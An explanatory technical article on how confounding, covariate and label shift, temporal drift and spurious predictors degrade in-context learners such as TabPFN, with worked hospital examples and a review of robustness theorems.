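# How confounding, covariate shift, temporal drift and spurious predictors mislead in-context learners

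## How models predict from labelled examples, and the kinds of shift they can meet

In-context learning is a way to make predictions with a machine-learning model without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The user gives the model some labelled examples, called the context, and a new case, called the query, and the model predicts the query's label. Large language models made the technique famous. Since 2022 it has spread to tables of data, where it now rivals the decision-tree methods that dominated for two decades.

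The technique relies on queries resembling the context. A hospital may hold labelled records from last year but need predictions for this year's patients. A bank may have repayment histories from one country but applicants from another. Statisticians call the difference between the two populations a distribution shift. A shift can be harmless or make the predictions useless, and the model's output can look much the same in either case.

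### Predicting one missing label

Take a small invented table from a hospital that wants to know which patients will be back within a month.

| Patient | Age | Nights in hospital | Ward | Readmitted within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 9 | B | yes |
| 2 | 47 | 2 | A | no |
| 3 | 76 | 7 | B | yes |
| 4 | 58 | 3 | A | no |
| 5 | 69 | 4 | A | no |
| Query | 73 | 8 | A | ? |

A conventional method would fit a model to the first five rows and then apply it to the sixth. An in-context learner instead takes all six rows together, with the last label blank, and outputs a probability of readmission in a single pass through the network, with no fitting step.

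The network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models. Its central operation, attention, updates the internal representation of each row with information from other rows, weighted by how well the rows match. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022) built a model of this kind, *TabPFN*, for small tables. Its labelled rows attend to one another, while a query row attends only to the labelled rows, so one query cannot influence the prediction for another.

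*TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, the company that now develops TabPFN, describes a later model in the same family whose output depends directly on the context. The model's last step in classification is to take a weighted average of the context labels, with more weight on rows whose representation resembles the query's. If patients 1 and 3 together received 40% of the weight, the predicted chance of readmission would be about 40%.

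The query in the table is deliberately ambiguous. The patient's eight-night hospital stay is similar to those of patients 1 and 3, but ward A matches the other patients. Five rows are too few to determine which column matters, so the answer depends heavily on what the network learned beforehand.

### How the network learns to do this

TabPFN is a prior-data fitted network (PFN), a type of model that *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced. A PFN learns its weights from synthetic tasks before any user's data arrive. At each training step, a program randomly draws a new task, meaning a rule that generates rows and labels, and uses it to make a dataset. It splits the dataset into context and queries and hides the query labels. The network outputs probabilities for the hidden labels, and the program scores them against the true labels and adjusts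 the weights slightly to improve the score.

The score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Training minimises the average cost:

Loss(θ) = E[ −log q(y | x, D; θ) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, D is the context, x is the query's features, y is its true label and q is the network's predicted probability. The average is taken over datasets drawn from the pretraining prior, the distribution of synthetic tasks that the designers chose.

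Müller and colleagues proved that this loss is lowest when the network's output equals the posterior predictive, the answer that Bayesian statistics would give under the same prior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, t) p(t | D) dt

Each possible task t contributes a prediction, weighted by how well that task fits the data. In most current PFNs, the weights also depend on the query's features, as Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026) showed in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. For the hospital query, tasks in which long stays lead to readmission and tasks in which ward B does both fit the five rows. The output is a compromise between their predictions, and the balance depends on how common each kind of task was in pretraining.

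Synthetic tasks come mainly from structural causal models, which are graphs where each variable is computed from its direct causes and random noise, or z = f(causes of z, noise). The generator draws a random graph and random functions, picks some variables as feature columns and one as the label, and leaves the rest out of the table. To fill each row, it draws fresh noise for every variable and computes the variables in order from causes to effects. The label may be a cause or an effect of the features. A variable left out of the table may also affect both a feature and the label, so the pretraining data can include hidden common causes. TabPFN is still not a tool for causal questions. Hollmann and colleagues describe its outputs as predictions based on association, which assume only that structural causal models describe common datasets well.

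The first TabPFN trained on about 9.2 million datasets, in 18,000 batches of 512. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports around 100 million synthetic datasets per training run for the second version.

During pretraining, the query is one more row of the same synthetic dataset as the context. As Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data*, the program draws a data distribution P, then draws both the context rows and the query from P. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, identify this construction as the reason PFNs can fail silently. Standard pretraining does not reward a network for allowing that a query might come from a different distribution than the context.

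Some designers have begun to relax the assumption that the context and queries come from a single population. TabPFN-3 added synthetic tasks with change over time and tasks that require prediction outside the range of the context. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes its successor, which added tasks whose queries come from a different group than the context, such as patients at a new hospital. The single-population assumption is therefore only a default of PFN pretraining, and evidence from an older model may not apply to a newer one.

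### Three kinds of in-context learner

Most of the evidence about shift comes from tabular foundation models, pretrained models such as TabPFN and TabICL that predict on new tables in context. The size of table they can handle has grown quickly, from up to 1,000 labelled rows for the first TabPFN to a million for TabPFN-3.5, which leads several public benchmarks.

Language models do something similar with text. In an example from *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the prompt lists several texts labelled by sentiment, followed by an unlabelled one, and the model supplies the missing label. But the pretraining is quite different. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous mixture of sources, and nobody can specify the distribution of tasks in that mixture. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves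 the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) says this also makes it hard to quantify how far a given test lies from the pretraining data, so it uses the probability that the model assigns to the prompt as a proxy.

Small transformers trained on regression problems are at the other extreme. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, studied a network with a single simplified attention layer. Every training prompt used a new random coefficient vector w, and the label of an input x was the linear function ⟨w, x⟩. This setting is simple enough that they could derive a formula for the trained network's predictions and use it to determine how each shift affects them. The simplicity also makes the setting less realistic. Mao and colleagues caution that most work of this kind uses transformers with fewer than six layers,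 and that the conclusions may not generalise to larger ones.

### Names for the ways two populations differ

In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) list confounding, covariate shift, temporal drift and spurious predictors as "the primary failure modes" of in-context learners. They give this as a reason to simulate such problems during pretraining, and do not rank them against other sources of error. The list is useful, but its terms describe different kinds of things. Covariate shift refers to a change in part of a probability distribution, confounding to a causal structure, spurious predictors to the behaviour of a single column, and temporal drift to the passage of time.

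The distributional terms are the most exact. Write X for the features and Y for the label. Their joint distribution factors as

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X)

where P(X) describes how often each sort of case turns up and P(Y | X) describes how the label behaves for a case of that sort. A context–query shift is any difference between the joint distribution behind the context and the one behind the queries.

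In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. If the queries come from a geriatric clinic, for example, the patients are older, but a 73-year-old with eight nights on ward A is as likely to return as before. In concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes. If the hospital starts a programme of home visits, the same 73-year-old may now be much less likely to return, in which case predictions based on the old labels would overestimate the risk.

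Label shift is defined with the other factorisation, P(X, Y) = P(Y) P(X | Y). The label frequencies P(Y) change while P(X | Y), the profile of patients within each label, stays the same. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a tabular foundation model, produces such shifts by drawing rows from one structural causal model and then sampling them with unequal weights. A shift the paper rates as mild changes the class split in a two-class problem from 50/50 to about 72/28.

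A change in label frequencies alone can reverse a prediction. If a patient's chance of readmission was 30% when the classes were balanced, and readmissions rise to 72% of cases while nothing else changes, Bayes' rule puts the same patient's chance at about 52%. So label shift usually alters P(Y | X) too, and on a strict reading it often counts as concept shift. The separate name is still useful because a change that comes entirely from label frequencies has a known form and is much easier to correct.

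Confounding is a causal structure in which a confounder, a variable that is often unmeasured, influences both a feature and the label. Bouadi and colleagues simulate one by drawing a hidden value z for each row, then adding one multiple of z to some feature columns and another to the label. In the hospital table, severity of illness could be a confounder if the sickest patients go to ward B and are also the ones who come back. Ward would then predict readmission without causing it. Confounding alone is not a shift. As long as the hospital keeps assigning wards in the same way, the association also holds for the queries and remains useful for prediction.

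A spurious predictor is a feature that predicts the label in the context through a link that may not hold for the queries. The link may weaken, vanish or reverse in another environment, meaning a source of data with its own conditions, such as a different hospital or year. Bouadi and colleagues construct columns that equal λ times the standardised label plus noise in the context, and sρλ times the label plus noise in the queries, where ρ is at most 1 and s is +1 or −1. With λ = 2, ρ = 0.5 and s = −1, the column rises by two units for each unit increase in the label in the context, but falls by one unit in the queries.

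Temporal drift is any kind of change over time. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) define covariate shift, label shift and concept drift much as above, and add that over time these rarely occur in isolation. In their collection of scientific abstracts from 2000 to 2025, for example, the mix of subjects changed, which is label shift, and so did the vocabulary, which is covariate shift.

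These categories overlap. If the hospital stops sending its sickest patients to ward B in January, then severity, a confounder, had made the ward a spurious predictor, and P(Y | X) has changed for the recorded columns. The change is also drift, which can include every other shift on the list.

The names papers give to shifts need checking for the same reason. Bouadi and colleagues use "covariate shift" for a rescaling of some query columns, x → ax + b, that leaves the labels unchanged. This is like a new hospital counting the day of admission as an extra night. The illness behaves as before, but a recorded "8" now means what "7" used to mean. The relation between the recorded column and the label has therefore changed, which is concept shift by the definition above.

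### Two mismatches that papers often merge

In this literature, "distribution shift" can mean either a difference between the pretraining tasks and the user's task, or a difference between the context and the queries within the user's task.

*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a pretraining mismatch. Every task is a linear regression with its own coefficient β, which is drawn from one distribution during pretraining and another at test time. Context and query still share the same β, so there is no shift between them. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats this as generalisation at the level of tasks instead of samples. Tong and Zeng (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, ask whether a language model prompt can succeed when its instruction, or the task itself, lies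 outside what pretraining covered.

Papers use similar terms for different shifts. Zhang and colleagues use "covariate shift" when the inputs in the user's prompt follow a different distribution from the inputs in pretraining, and "query shift" when a query differs from its own context. *CRUMB* (2026), a paper on choosing context rows for PFNs, uses "covariate drift" for a difference between the labelled rows and the queries, which is close to Zhang and colleagues' "query shift".

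The difference has consequences, and the one-layer network of Zhang and colleagues shows them in a line of algebra. With a single feature and long prompts, its prediction is approximately

prediction ≈ (S / Λ) · w · x

where x is the query, w the true coefficient, Λ the variance of inputs in pretraining and S the variance of inputs in the context. If S equals Λ, the prediction is correct for any x, even one far from every example. If the context has twice the variance of the pretraining data, the prediction is twice what it should be, even when the query looks exactly like the context. The weights have stored the old variance, and a longer context does not remove it. In this toy setting a context–query shift is harmless and a pretraining mismatch is ruinous. The harmlessness depends on the labels being exactly linear everywhere, which real tables do not promise. Zhang and colleagues also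 found larger, nonlinear transformers more robust to the change in variance.

Lv and colleagues conflate the two gaps. They study people who alter their data to get a better decision, such as loan applicants who adjust the income they report once they know how the lender scores it. The labelled records predate the manipulation and the new applications follow it, so this is a context–query shift, but their theory treats it as a mismatch between the pretraining prior and the deployed task. There is some logic to this, since a standard PFN handles shifted queries badly partly because its pretraining contained none, and a prior with shifted tasks narrows both gaps. But their remedy changes the context. They add examples that imitate manipulated applications, so that the context resembles the queries again.

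From here on, the subject is context–query shift, which in-context learners face with fixed weights. Users of a conventional model usually respond to a shift by reweighting the data or collecting more, then refitting. A user can fine-tune a PFN, but Nguyen and colleagues call retraining prohibitive and warn that it can degrade performance. In a case study on spam filtering with simulated manipulation, Lv and colleagues found that the time and data needed for fine-tuning rose quickly as manipulation became more frequent, while adapting through the context still needed much less.

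Without retraining the model, a user can mainly change the context, by choosing which labelled rows go in, which columns they carry, and how recent they are. *CRUMB* argues for choosing rows whose distribution matches the queries, because a uniform sample of the labelled data reflects the old population. A smaller context is also faster to process, since the compute needed for attention often grows with the square of the number of rows. However, selection can only draw on labelled cases that already exist, so a bank with no past borrowers like its new applicants has no matching rows to choose.

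## Why a mismatch between examples and queries matters

A PFN returns a probability for any query, even one from a population that its context does not represent. Pretraining teaches the network to approximate the Bayesian posterior predictive, so the reliability of that probability depends on the assumptions behind the posterior predictive. One assumption is that the context and the query come from the same task. When they don't, extra labelled rows may correct the prediction, have no effect or make it worse, depending on how the context and the query differ.

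### What the posterior predictive assumes

The posterior predictive averages the predictions of all possible tasks t, weighting each by p(t | D), its probability given the context D. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) describes the underlying statistical model, in which one task is drawn from the prior, and every context row and the query are then drawn independently from that task.

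Because the rows are drawn independently, their order does not matter. A record from 2019 counts as much as one from last week, unless the date is a column and the prior contains tasks in which dates matter. The query comes from the same task, so everything the model learns about t from the context applies to the query in full. The formula does not allow the labelling rule to change between the context and the query. Real deployments often break this assumption, and *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that every model it covered did worse under shift.

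The prior also has to contain the true task, or something close to it. Nagler proved that, under regularity conditions, the posterior predictive approaches the prior's closest approximation to the truth as the context grows. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra log loss from using one distribution when another is true. The result covers almost every case that the context's population can produce, but no cases outside it. If a hospital's records include nobody over 80, the prediction for an 85-year-old still depends largely on the prior, even with a million records.

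Finally, the network has to compute the formula well. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, compared a PFN with a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian regression method, on house prices in Sacramento. The PFN approximated the Gaussian process closely except in areas with no nearby houses in the context.

The weights p(t | D) leave out the query's own features. Nagler pointed out that this is correct only under a further assumption, that the prior treats the distribution of the features and the labelling rule as independent. He thought existing PFN priors did this, and called the alternative, in which a test case's features carry information about the labelling rule, "unintuitive". Kobialka and colleagues, including Nagler, have since shown that ordinary pretraining produces this dependence.

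### The query as evidence about the task

During pretraining, the query's features come from the same synthetic task as the context, so they carry some information about which task it is. The loss rewards the network for using that information. Kobialka and colleagues therefore separate two predictions:

context-updated: ∫ p(y | x, t) p(t | D) dt

query-updated: ∫ p(y | x, t) p(t | D, x) dt, where p(t | D, x) ∝ p(x | t) p(t | D)

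Both versions evaluate the labelling rule at x. The query-updated version also gives more weight to tasks in which features like x are common, and it is the one that minimises the pretraining loss.

The difference can be large. Kobialka and colleagues built a small prior in which each task has two cluster centres, at different whole numbers between −4 and 4. A fair coin decides each row's class. Rows of class 0 scatter around the lower centre and rows of class 1 around the higher one, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose the context contains only rows of class 0, and enough of them to show that the lower centre is at 0. The higher centre is then equally likely to be at 1, 2, 3 or 4.

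Now suppose the query is at x = 1. Its probability of belonging to class 1 is 0.88 if the higher centre is at 1, 0.50 if that centre is at 2, and near zero otherwise. The context-updated prediction averages the four cases equally and comes to 0.35. But rows at x = 1 are much more common in a task that has a centre there. The query-updated prediction accounts for this by raising that task's weight from a quarter to about two thirds. The result is 0.68, so the query's position alone changes the most likely class.

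A prior is separable if P(X) and P(Y | X) are independent under it, so that even exact knowledge of the feature distribution would not help predict how the features relate to the label. Under a separable prior, the factor p(x | t) cancels and the two predictions agree. The cluster prior is not separable, because the same two centres determine both where the rows lie and how to label them.

Structural causal models generally have the same property. Suppose a cause has variance 1, its effect equals twice the cause plus noise of variance 1, and the generator chooses at random which of the two is the label. If the label is the effect, the feature has variance 1 and the label varies around its prediction with variance 1. If the label is the cause, the feature has variance 5 and the label varies around its prediction with variance only 0.2. The variance of the feature column therefore indicates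 how closely the label can be predicted.

Mixing generators has a similar effect. The first TabPFN drew half its datasets from structural causal models and half from random neural networks, and TabICL mixes neural and tree-based generators. Kobialka and colleagues proved that a mixture of two separable priors stays separable only if the two priors are the same for how features are distributed or for how labels depend on them.

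The difference between the two predictions has an exact form:

gap(y | x, D) = Cov[ p(y | x, t), p(x | t) ] / m(x | D)

The covariance is taken over the tasks that remain plausible after the context. The denominator, called the feature predictive, is the average of p(x | t) over those tasks. It measures how common a query like x should be given the context. The gap is positive when the tasks that make x likely also favour label y. In the cluster example, the gap is 0.68 − 0.35 = 0.33.

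To see which prediction a network learns, Kobialka and colleagues trained small TabICL models from scratch on the cluster prior in two ways. In ordinary pretraining, the task that generated the query's features also determined its label. In the control version, the query was labelled by a fresh task drawn from those compatible with the context, which cut the link between the query's position and the labelling rule. With two context rows, the ordinary network's output differed from the context-updated prediction by almost exactly the gap in the formula. The control network's output almost matched that prediction. The gap was widest when both context rows had the same class, because the query was then the only clue to the other cluster's position. Judging the ordinary network against the context-updated prediction would have overstated its error by a factor of about 95.

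Using the query this way can help. Kobialka and colleagues also trained a variant, SemiTabICL, that accepts extra unlabelled rows from the same population. Across 150 real datasets, it was on average 0.63 percentage points more accurate than a matching model without the extra rows.

It can also do harm if the prior is misspecified, meaning that no task in it matches the data. As the context grows, the posterior then settles on the task with the smallest total divergence from the truth, which is a sum of two parts:

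KL(truth, task) = KL for the features + average KL for the labels given the features

The posterior can settle on a task that describes the features well and the labels badly. In a construction by Kobialka and colleagues, the true feature and label are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the prior contains two tasks. With one choice of their free parameter, task A has the labels exactly right but puts the mean of the feature at 2.45, for a total divergence of 3. Task B has the feature right but puts the mean of the label at 2, for a total divergence of 2. The posterior settles on B because its total divergence is smaller, and every prediction is then off by two standard deviations. Other parameter values make the error arbitrarily large, and more context only concentrates the posterior further on B. A separable prior avoids this because it would also contain a task that combines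 B's features with A's labels.

The same thing could happen with a real table whose columns look unlike anything in the synthetic data, but it is unknown whether it does. Kobialka and colleagues say that they have shown only what can go wrong, and that testing a production model would require retraining it at full scale with a separable version of its prior.

### Queries from another population

Kobialka and colleagues assume throughout that the context and the query share a task. The consequence for a shifted query is a derivation from their formula, not a result in their paper. Suppose that the labelling rule stays the same, but something outside the task, such as a new referral policy, decides which cases become queries. The query's features then follow a distribution Q(X) that is the same whichever task is true, and Bayes' rule gives

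p(t | D, x) ∝ Q(x) p(t | D) ∝ p(t | D)

Q(x) does not depend on t, so it drops out, and the correct answer is now the context-updated prediction. An ordinary PFN still multiplies by p(x | t), so even a perfectly trained one is off by the gap. Suppose a clinic in the cluster example refers only cases with x = 1. A query's position then gives no information about the centres, and the correct probability is 0.35, but the PFN returns 0.68.

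Kobialka and colleagues do discuss a closely related problem in Bayesian optimisation, where an algorithm uses a model's predictions to choose the next experiment. A PFN used this way treats each candidate's location as a random draw from the task, although the search algorithm picked it. The context has the same problem, because the algorithm chose those rows too.

A longer context helps with only some queries. As the posterior concentrates on one task, the gap vanishes on average over queries typical of that task's features, but a shift tends to produce atypical queries. Suppose the context has cut a rival task's weight to 1%, but the query is 1,000 times as likely under the rival as under the favoured task. That single query raises the rival's weight to 91%.

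How much of the guarantee still holds depends on how well the queries overlap with the population the posterior has settled on. If no kind of case is more than M times as common among the queries as in that population, the bound on the average error grows by at most a factor of M and still shrinks to zero as context is added. There is no bound on the error for kinds of case that the population lacks.

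### One example, three shifts

A separable prior removes the query effect, but not the damage from a mismatch. Go back to the hospital, and let x = 1 stand for ward B, x = 0 for ward A and y = 1 for readmission. In the population behind the context, 80% of ward B patients return and 20% of ward A patients do:

P(y=1 | x=1) = 0.8 and P(y=1 | x=0) = 0.2

The learner is an ideal Bayesian with an independent uniform prior on each rate. After n patients from ward B, of whom k returned, its prediction for the next one is (k + 1) / (n + 2). The measure of damage is excess log loss, the average extra cost compared with a forecaster who knows the true rate. If the true rate is r and the prediction is q, it equals

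r log(r / q) + (1 − r) log((1 − r) / (1 − q))

**Covariate shift.** Suppose ward B supplies only 2% of the records but every query is a ward B patient, and the readmission rates have not changed. If exactly 2 of 100 context rows come from ward B, the expected prediction is (2 × 0.8 + 1) / 4 = 0.65. (If the number of ward B rows varies by chance, the expected prediction falls to about 0.63.) With 10,000 rows, 200 of them from ward B, it is 161 / 202, or about 0.797, so more data brings the prediction close to ward B's rate of 0.8.

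Choosing better rows also helps. A user with room for only 100 rows could take them all from those 200 ward B records, which brings the expected prediction to 0.794. *CRUMB* likewise proposes matching the context to the queries. Both remedies work only if the network relies on the relevant rows, as the ideal learner does. Nagler showed that a fixed network's systematic error disappears with more context only if its predictions depend mainly on rows near the query. The transformer in early PFNs did not ensure this.

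**Drift.** Now let half the records come from ward B, so that relevant rows are plentiful. The hospital has since started a programme of home visits, and the readmission rate for ward B has fallen to 60%. All the labelled rows predate the change. As they accumulate, the prediction tends to 0.8 and the excess log loss to

0.6 log(0.6 / 0.8) + 0.4 log(0.4 / 0.2) = 0.105

No quantity of old rows will bring this down to zero.

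**Confounding.** In the last variant the hidden cause is severity, u, and half the patients are severe cases. The label y equals u with probability 0.875, so severe cases usually return and mild ones usually do not. The ward x equals u with probability 0.9, because the hospital sends most severe cases to ward B. Among ward B patients, the readmission rate is

0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8

and for ward A the same sum gives 0.2, so the records look just as before. A second hospital assigns wards by whichever bed is free. There x is unrelated to u, and the true rate is 0.5 on both wards. The learner still predicts 0.8 for ward B, and its excess log loss tends to

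0.5 log(0.5 / 0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.223

Accuracy falls from 80% to chance (50%), even though the illness behaves the same way at both hospitals. Half the patients are still on ward B and half still return, so the feature and the label are each as common as before.

The next table gives the expected excess log loss for a ward B query, by the number of ward B rows in the context.

| Ward B rows in the context | Covariate shift (true rate 0.8) | Drift (true rate 0.6) | Confounding (true rate 0.5) |
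|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.093 | 0.052 | 0.098 |
| 200 | 0.002 | 0.105 | 0.223 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.105 | 0.223 |

With two relevant rows, the confounded case and the covariate shift produce about the same excess loss. With 200, the covariate shift has almost no effect, while the other two cases have become worse than having no data. This is partly because of the numbers chosen, since a learner with no data predicts 0.5, which is close to the new rates. If the rate for ward B had risen to 95% instead, keeping the old rows would have reduced the excess loss from 0.495 to 0.094. Whatever the rates, though, adding rows from before a change in P(Y | X) cannot remove the error that the change causes.

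A better network can't solve this problem either. When half the records come from ward B, the model gets the same kind of context and the same query whether the hospital is unchanged, has begun home visits or assigns beds differently. Any model given only this input must give the same answer in all three cases, although the right answers are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 respectively. Telling the cases apart requires outside information, such as a few recent labels, a date or knowledge of how patients reach each ward.

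### What robustness theorems cover

These results are consistent with several recent theorems showing that in-context learners are robust to distribution shift. The two seem to conflict only when it is unclear what shifts in each theorem.

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, study regression tasks drawn from one distribution, π, in pretraining and from another, μ, at test time. They bound the network's excess error by

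4R √((χ²(μ, π) + 1) · ε) + 2B

R is a limit on the size of the true function, and ε is how far the network falls short of the best achievable pretraining loss. B is the ideal Bayesian predictor's error on the new tasks. The χ² term measures how unevenly μ reweights the pretraining tasks. If a deployment involves only a tenth of those tasks, in their original proportions, χ² + 1 equals 10 and the first term is about three times as large as without a shift. A larger network with more pretraining can make ε, and therefore the first term, arbitrarily small. B falls as the context grows, at the best rate any method could achieve. In simulations with 30 context rows, the error with a shift stayed close to the error without one.

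This is a strong result about a changed mix of tasks. But at test time, the procedure draws a task P from μ, then draws both the context and the query from P.

The other theorems share that design. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2025) split the error into the network's distance from the ideal Bayesian predictor and the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor has. If the inputs at prediction time follow a different distribution from those in pretraining, the mismatch affects only the network's distance from the ideal, by an amount at most proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. This is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The context and the query still share one labelling function. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked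 Language Models* derives a similar penalty for the distance between the pretraining and test distributions of tasks, and it also assumes that all the examples and the query come from a single task.

*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) considers the worst case over all task distributions within a given distance of the expected one. For simplified one-layer transformers on linear regression, it finds that the distance a model can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity. In synthetic experiments, the fitted exponent was 0.453, close to the 0.5 of a square root. An adversary in this setting can choose hard regression coefficients, but the examples in the context always share the query's coefficients.

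None of the four covers the hospital example. If the distribution of tasks in pretraining exactly matches the hospital's original situation, every distance in these bounds is zero, and the theorems imply that a large, well-trained network will come close to the ideal Bayesian prediction. After the drift, that prediction is 0.8 but the true rate is 0.6, so better pretraining brings the network closer to the wrong number.

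Wakayama and Suzuki's argument could probably be extended to covariate shift between context and query, because their distance counts the query's features separately and covariate shift leaves the labelling function fixed. Drift and the change in ward assignment alter that function, so this reasoning doesn't apply to them.

One could extend the theory by redefining a task as a pair of distributions, one for the context and one for the query. Standard pretraining contains only pairs in which the two distributions are the same, so a pair with different distributions lies outside the pretraining support. This makes the χ² term infinite and the bound of Ma and colleagues uninformative. They note that further training may be needed when the support changes. A Wasserstein bound would stay finite, but it would include a penalty that adding context rows does not reduce.

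Designers can put such pairs into the pretraining prior, and some recent PFNs include tasks with changing rules. The ideal prediction then averages over the possible situations. If the prior gives equal weight to the unchanged hospital, the one with home visits and the one that assigns beds differently, the prediction for ward B with a long context is the average of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, or 0.63. The average excess loss over the three situations falls from 0.109 for an ordinary PFN to 0.035, but at the unchanged hospital it rises from almost zero to 0.066.

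## Covariate shift and label shift

Covariate shift changes the mix of cases but leaves P(Y | X) unchanged, so every label in the context is still correct for the case it describes. However, the context may hold few rows near the query, as in the hospital where ward B supplied 2% of the records, or none at all. The in-context learner then has to extrapolate, and it may do so badly.

Under label shift, P(Y | X) changes by a factor that a user can often calculate, so correcting for it may take only a line of arithmetic.

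### Queries in a direction the context does not cover

The simplest failure appears in a single layer of linear attention, the kind of network that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett analysed. Its prediction for a query x multiplies the query by a learned matrix A and by a label-weighted average of the n context inputs:

prediction = xᵀ A · (1/n) Σ yᵢ xᵢ

If the pretraining inputs varied equally in every direction, A is a constant c times the identity matrix, and the formula becomes

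prediction = (c/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Each context label is now weighted in proportion to the dot product of its input with the query. If the query is orthogonal to every context input, all the dot products are zero, so the prediction is zero whatever the labels are.

Suppose the label equals 3 times the first feature plus 5 times the second, and the second feature is zero in every context row. A query with features (0, 1) has a true label of 5, but the network predicts 0. Adding more context rows in which the second feature is zero does not change this prediction.

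Zero is a reasonable guess here. The context carries no information about the second coefficient, and a Bayesian whose prior for the coefficients was centred on zero would have the same best estimate. But the Bayesian would also report a wide margin of error. This network outputs only a number, so a zero guessed without evidence looks the same as a zero supported by a thousand relevant rows. A PFN outputs a distribution, so it could in principle show the difference.

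Much of the work from 2023 and 2024 used similarly simple networks. Zhang and colleagues tried to make the one-layer network more robust by varying the input distribution from prompt to prompt during pretraining, but it stayed brittle. With a single feature and a long context, the prediction is proportional to S, the variance of the context inputs, so it is correct only if c = 1/S, and no single c works for every S. If the pretraining prompts have a variance of 1 or 3 equally often, the value of c with the lowest squared error is 5/14. Predictions are then 64% too small when the variance is 1 and 7% too large when it is 3. The larger nonlinear transformers in their experiments were less brittle, presumably because a deeper network can estimate the variance from the context and adjust for it.

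### How deeper transformers extrapolate

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, tested how far that robustness goes. They trained 12-layer transformers from scratch to predict the value of a polynomial from up to 40 examples, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. The labels had no noise, so ordinary least squares can recover the polynomial exactly from a handful of examples.

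Within that range, the transformers were almost perfect. Naim and colleagues then widened the range of the coefficients and left the inputs unchanged. The next table compares the transformers' mean squared error on straight lines with that of kernel ridge regression, a classical method given the same examples.

| Range of the coefficients | Transformer | Kernel ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 (as in pretraining) | 0.000009 | 0.00002 |
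| ±2 | 0.04 | 0.00009 |
| ±3 | 0.62 | 0.0002 |
| ±5 | 4.29 | 0.0007 |
| ±10 | 27.06 | 0.0023 |

Larger coefficients produce larger labels, which accounts for part of the rise in error. But the error relative to the size of the labels also rose, from almost 0 to 0.65, where 1 is the error from always predicting zero. Polynomials up to degree 6 gave much the same curve.

This headline result is about a mismatch with pretraining, because the examples and the query still share one polynomial. Other tests in the paper come closer to covariate shift. In one, the inputs had ten features and the labels came from random neural networks, a setting modelled on part of TabPFN's pretraining. Tripling the range of both the context and query inputs, with the function unchanged, raised the relative error from 0.23 to 0.77. In another test, 40 context examples stayed inside the pretraining range and only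 the query moved outward. The predictions levelled off at finite values that depended on the direction in which the query moved.

Naim and colleagues trace the failure to two properties of the architecture. One is output saturation. A standard transformer normalises the query's representation just before computing the prediction, which limits the length of that vector. The prediction is a continuous function of the vector, so its size is also limited, and every non-constant polynomial eventually exceeds that limit.

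The other property is that attention concentrates on few examples. Attention weights are exponentials of match scores, divided by their sum. If the best-matching of n examples leads all the others by a margin Δ, its weight is at least

1 / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−Δ))

With 40 examples, a margin of 2 guarantees the top-scoring example 16% of the attention weight, and a margin of 8 guarantees it 99%. The measured margin grew as queries left the pretraining range. Naim and colleagues also computed an effective number of examples, 1 / Σ aᵢ², where aᵢ are the attention weights. It equals n when all n examples have equal weight and 1 when a single example has all the weight. For queries from a range nine times as wide as in pretraining, the first-layer average fell to about 1.8, which is less than the two points needed to fit a line.

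Neither property fully explains the collapse, because removing either one did not prevent it. Naim and colleagues retrained the network without the final normalisation. The retrained network was just as accurate inside the original range, but its error at ±10 was 36, worse than before. This suggests that the original network had not computed correct values that the normalisation then distorted. Softening the attention of a trained network did not help either, and strong softening increased the error at large shifts. Networks trained from scratch with softer attention, or with one of several alternative attention mechanisms, failed in the same way.

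If every label in the context doubles, the prediction from least-squares regression doubles too. But in a further test, the transformers' predictions grew by less than the labels did, with or without the final normalisation.

Wider pretraining helped most. A network trained on inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5 had an error of 1.61 at ±10, compared with 27.06 for the original network. But its error inside the original range was 0.01, compared with 0.000009 for the original. Training on a range of ±100 produced huge errors even within that range, which Naim and colleagues think may be due to the enormous labels.

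These were small networks trained on noiseless synthetic functions, so the numbers don't transfer to TabPFN. Output saturation also matters less in classification, since a probability can't exceed 1. The alternatives have trouble extrapolating too. A decision tree, for instance, predicts a constant beyond its outermost split. *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?* (2025) compared out-of-the-box TabPFN with specialised methods from recent statistics papers on three problems, including prediction under covariate shift, and TabPFN often did better.

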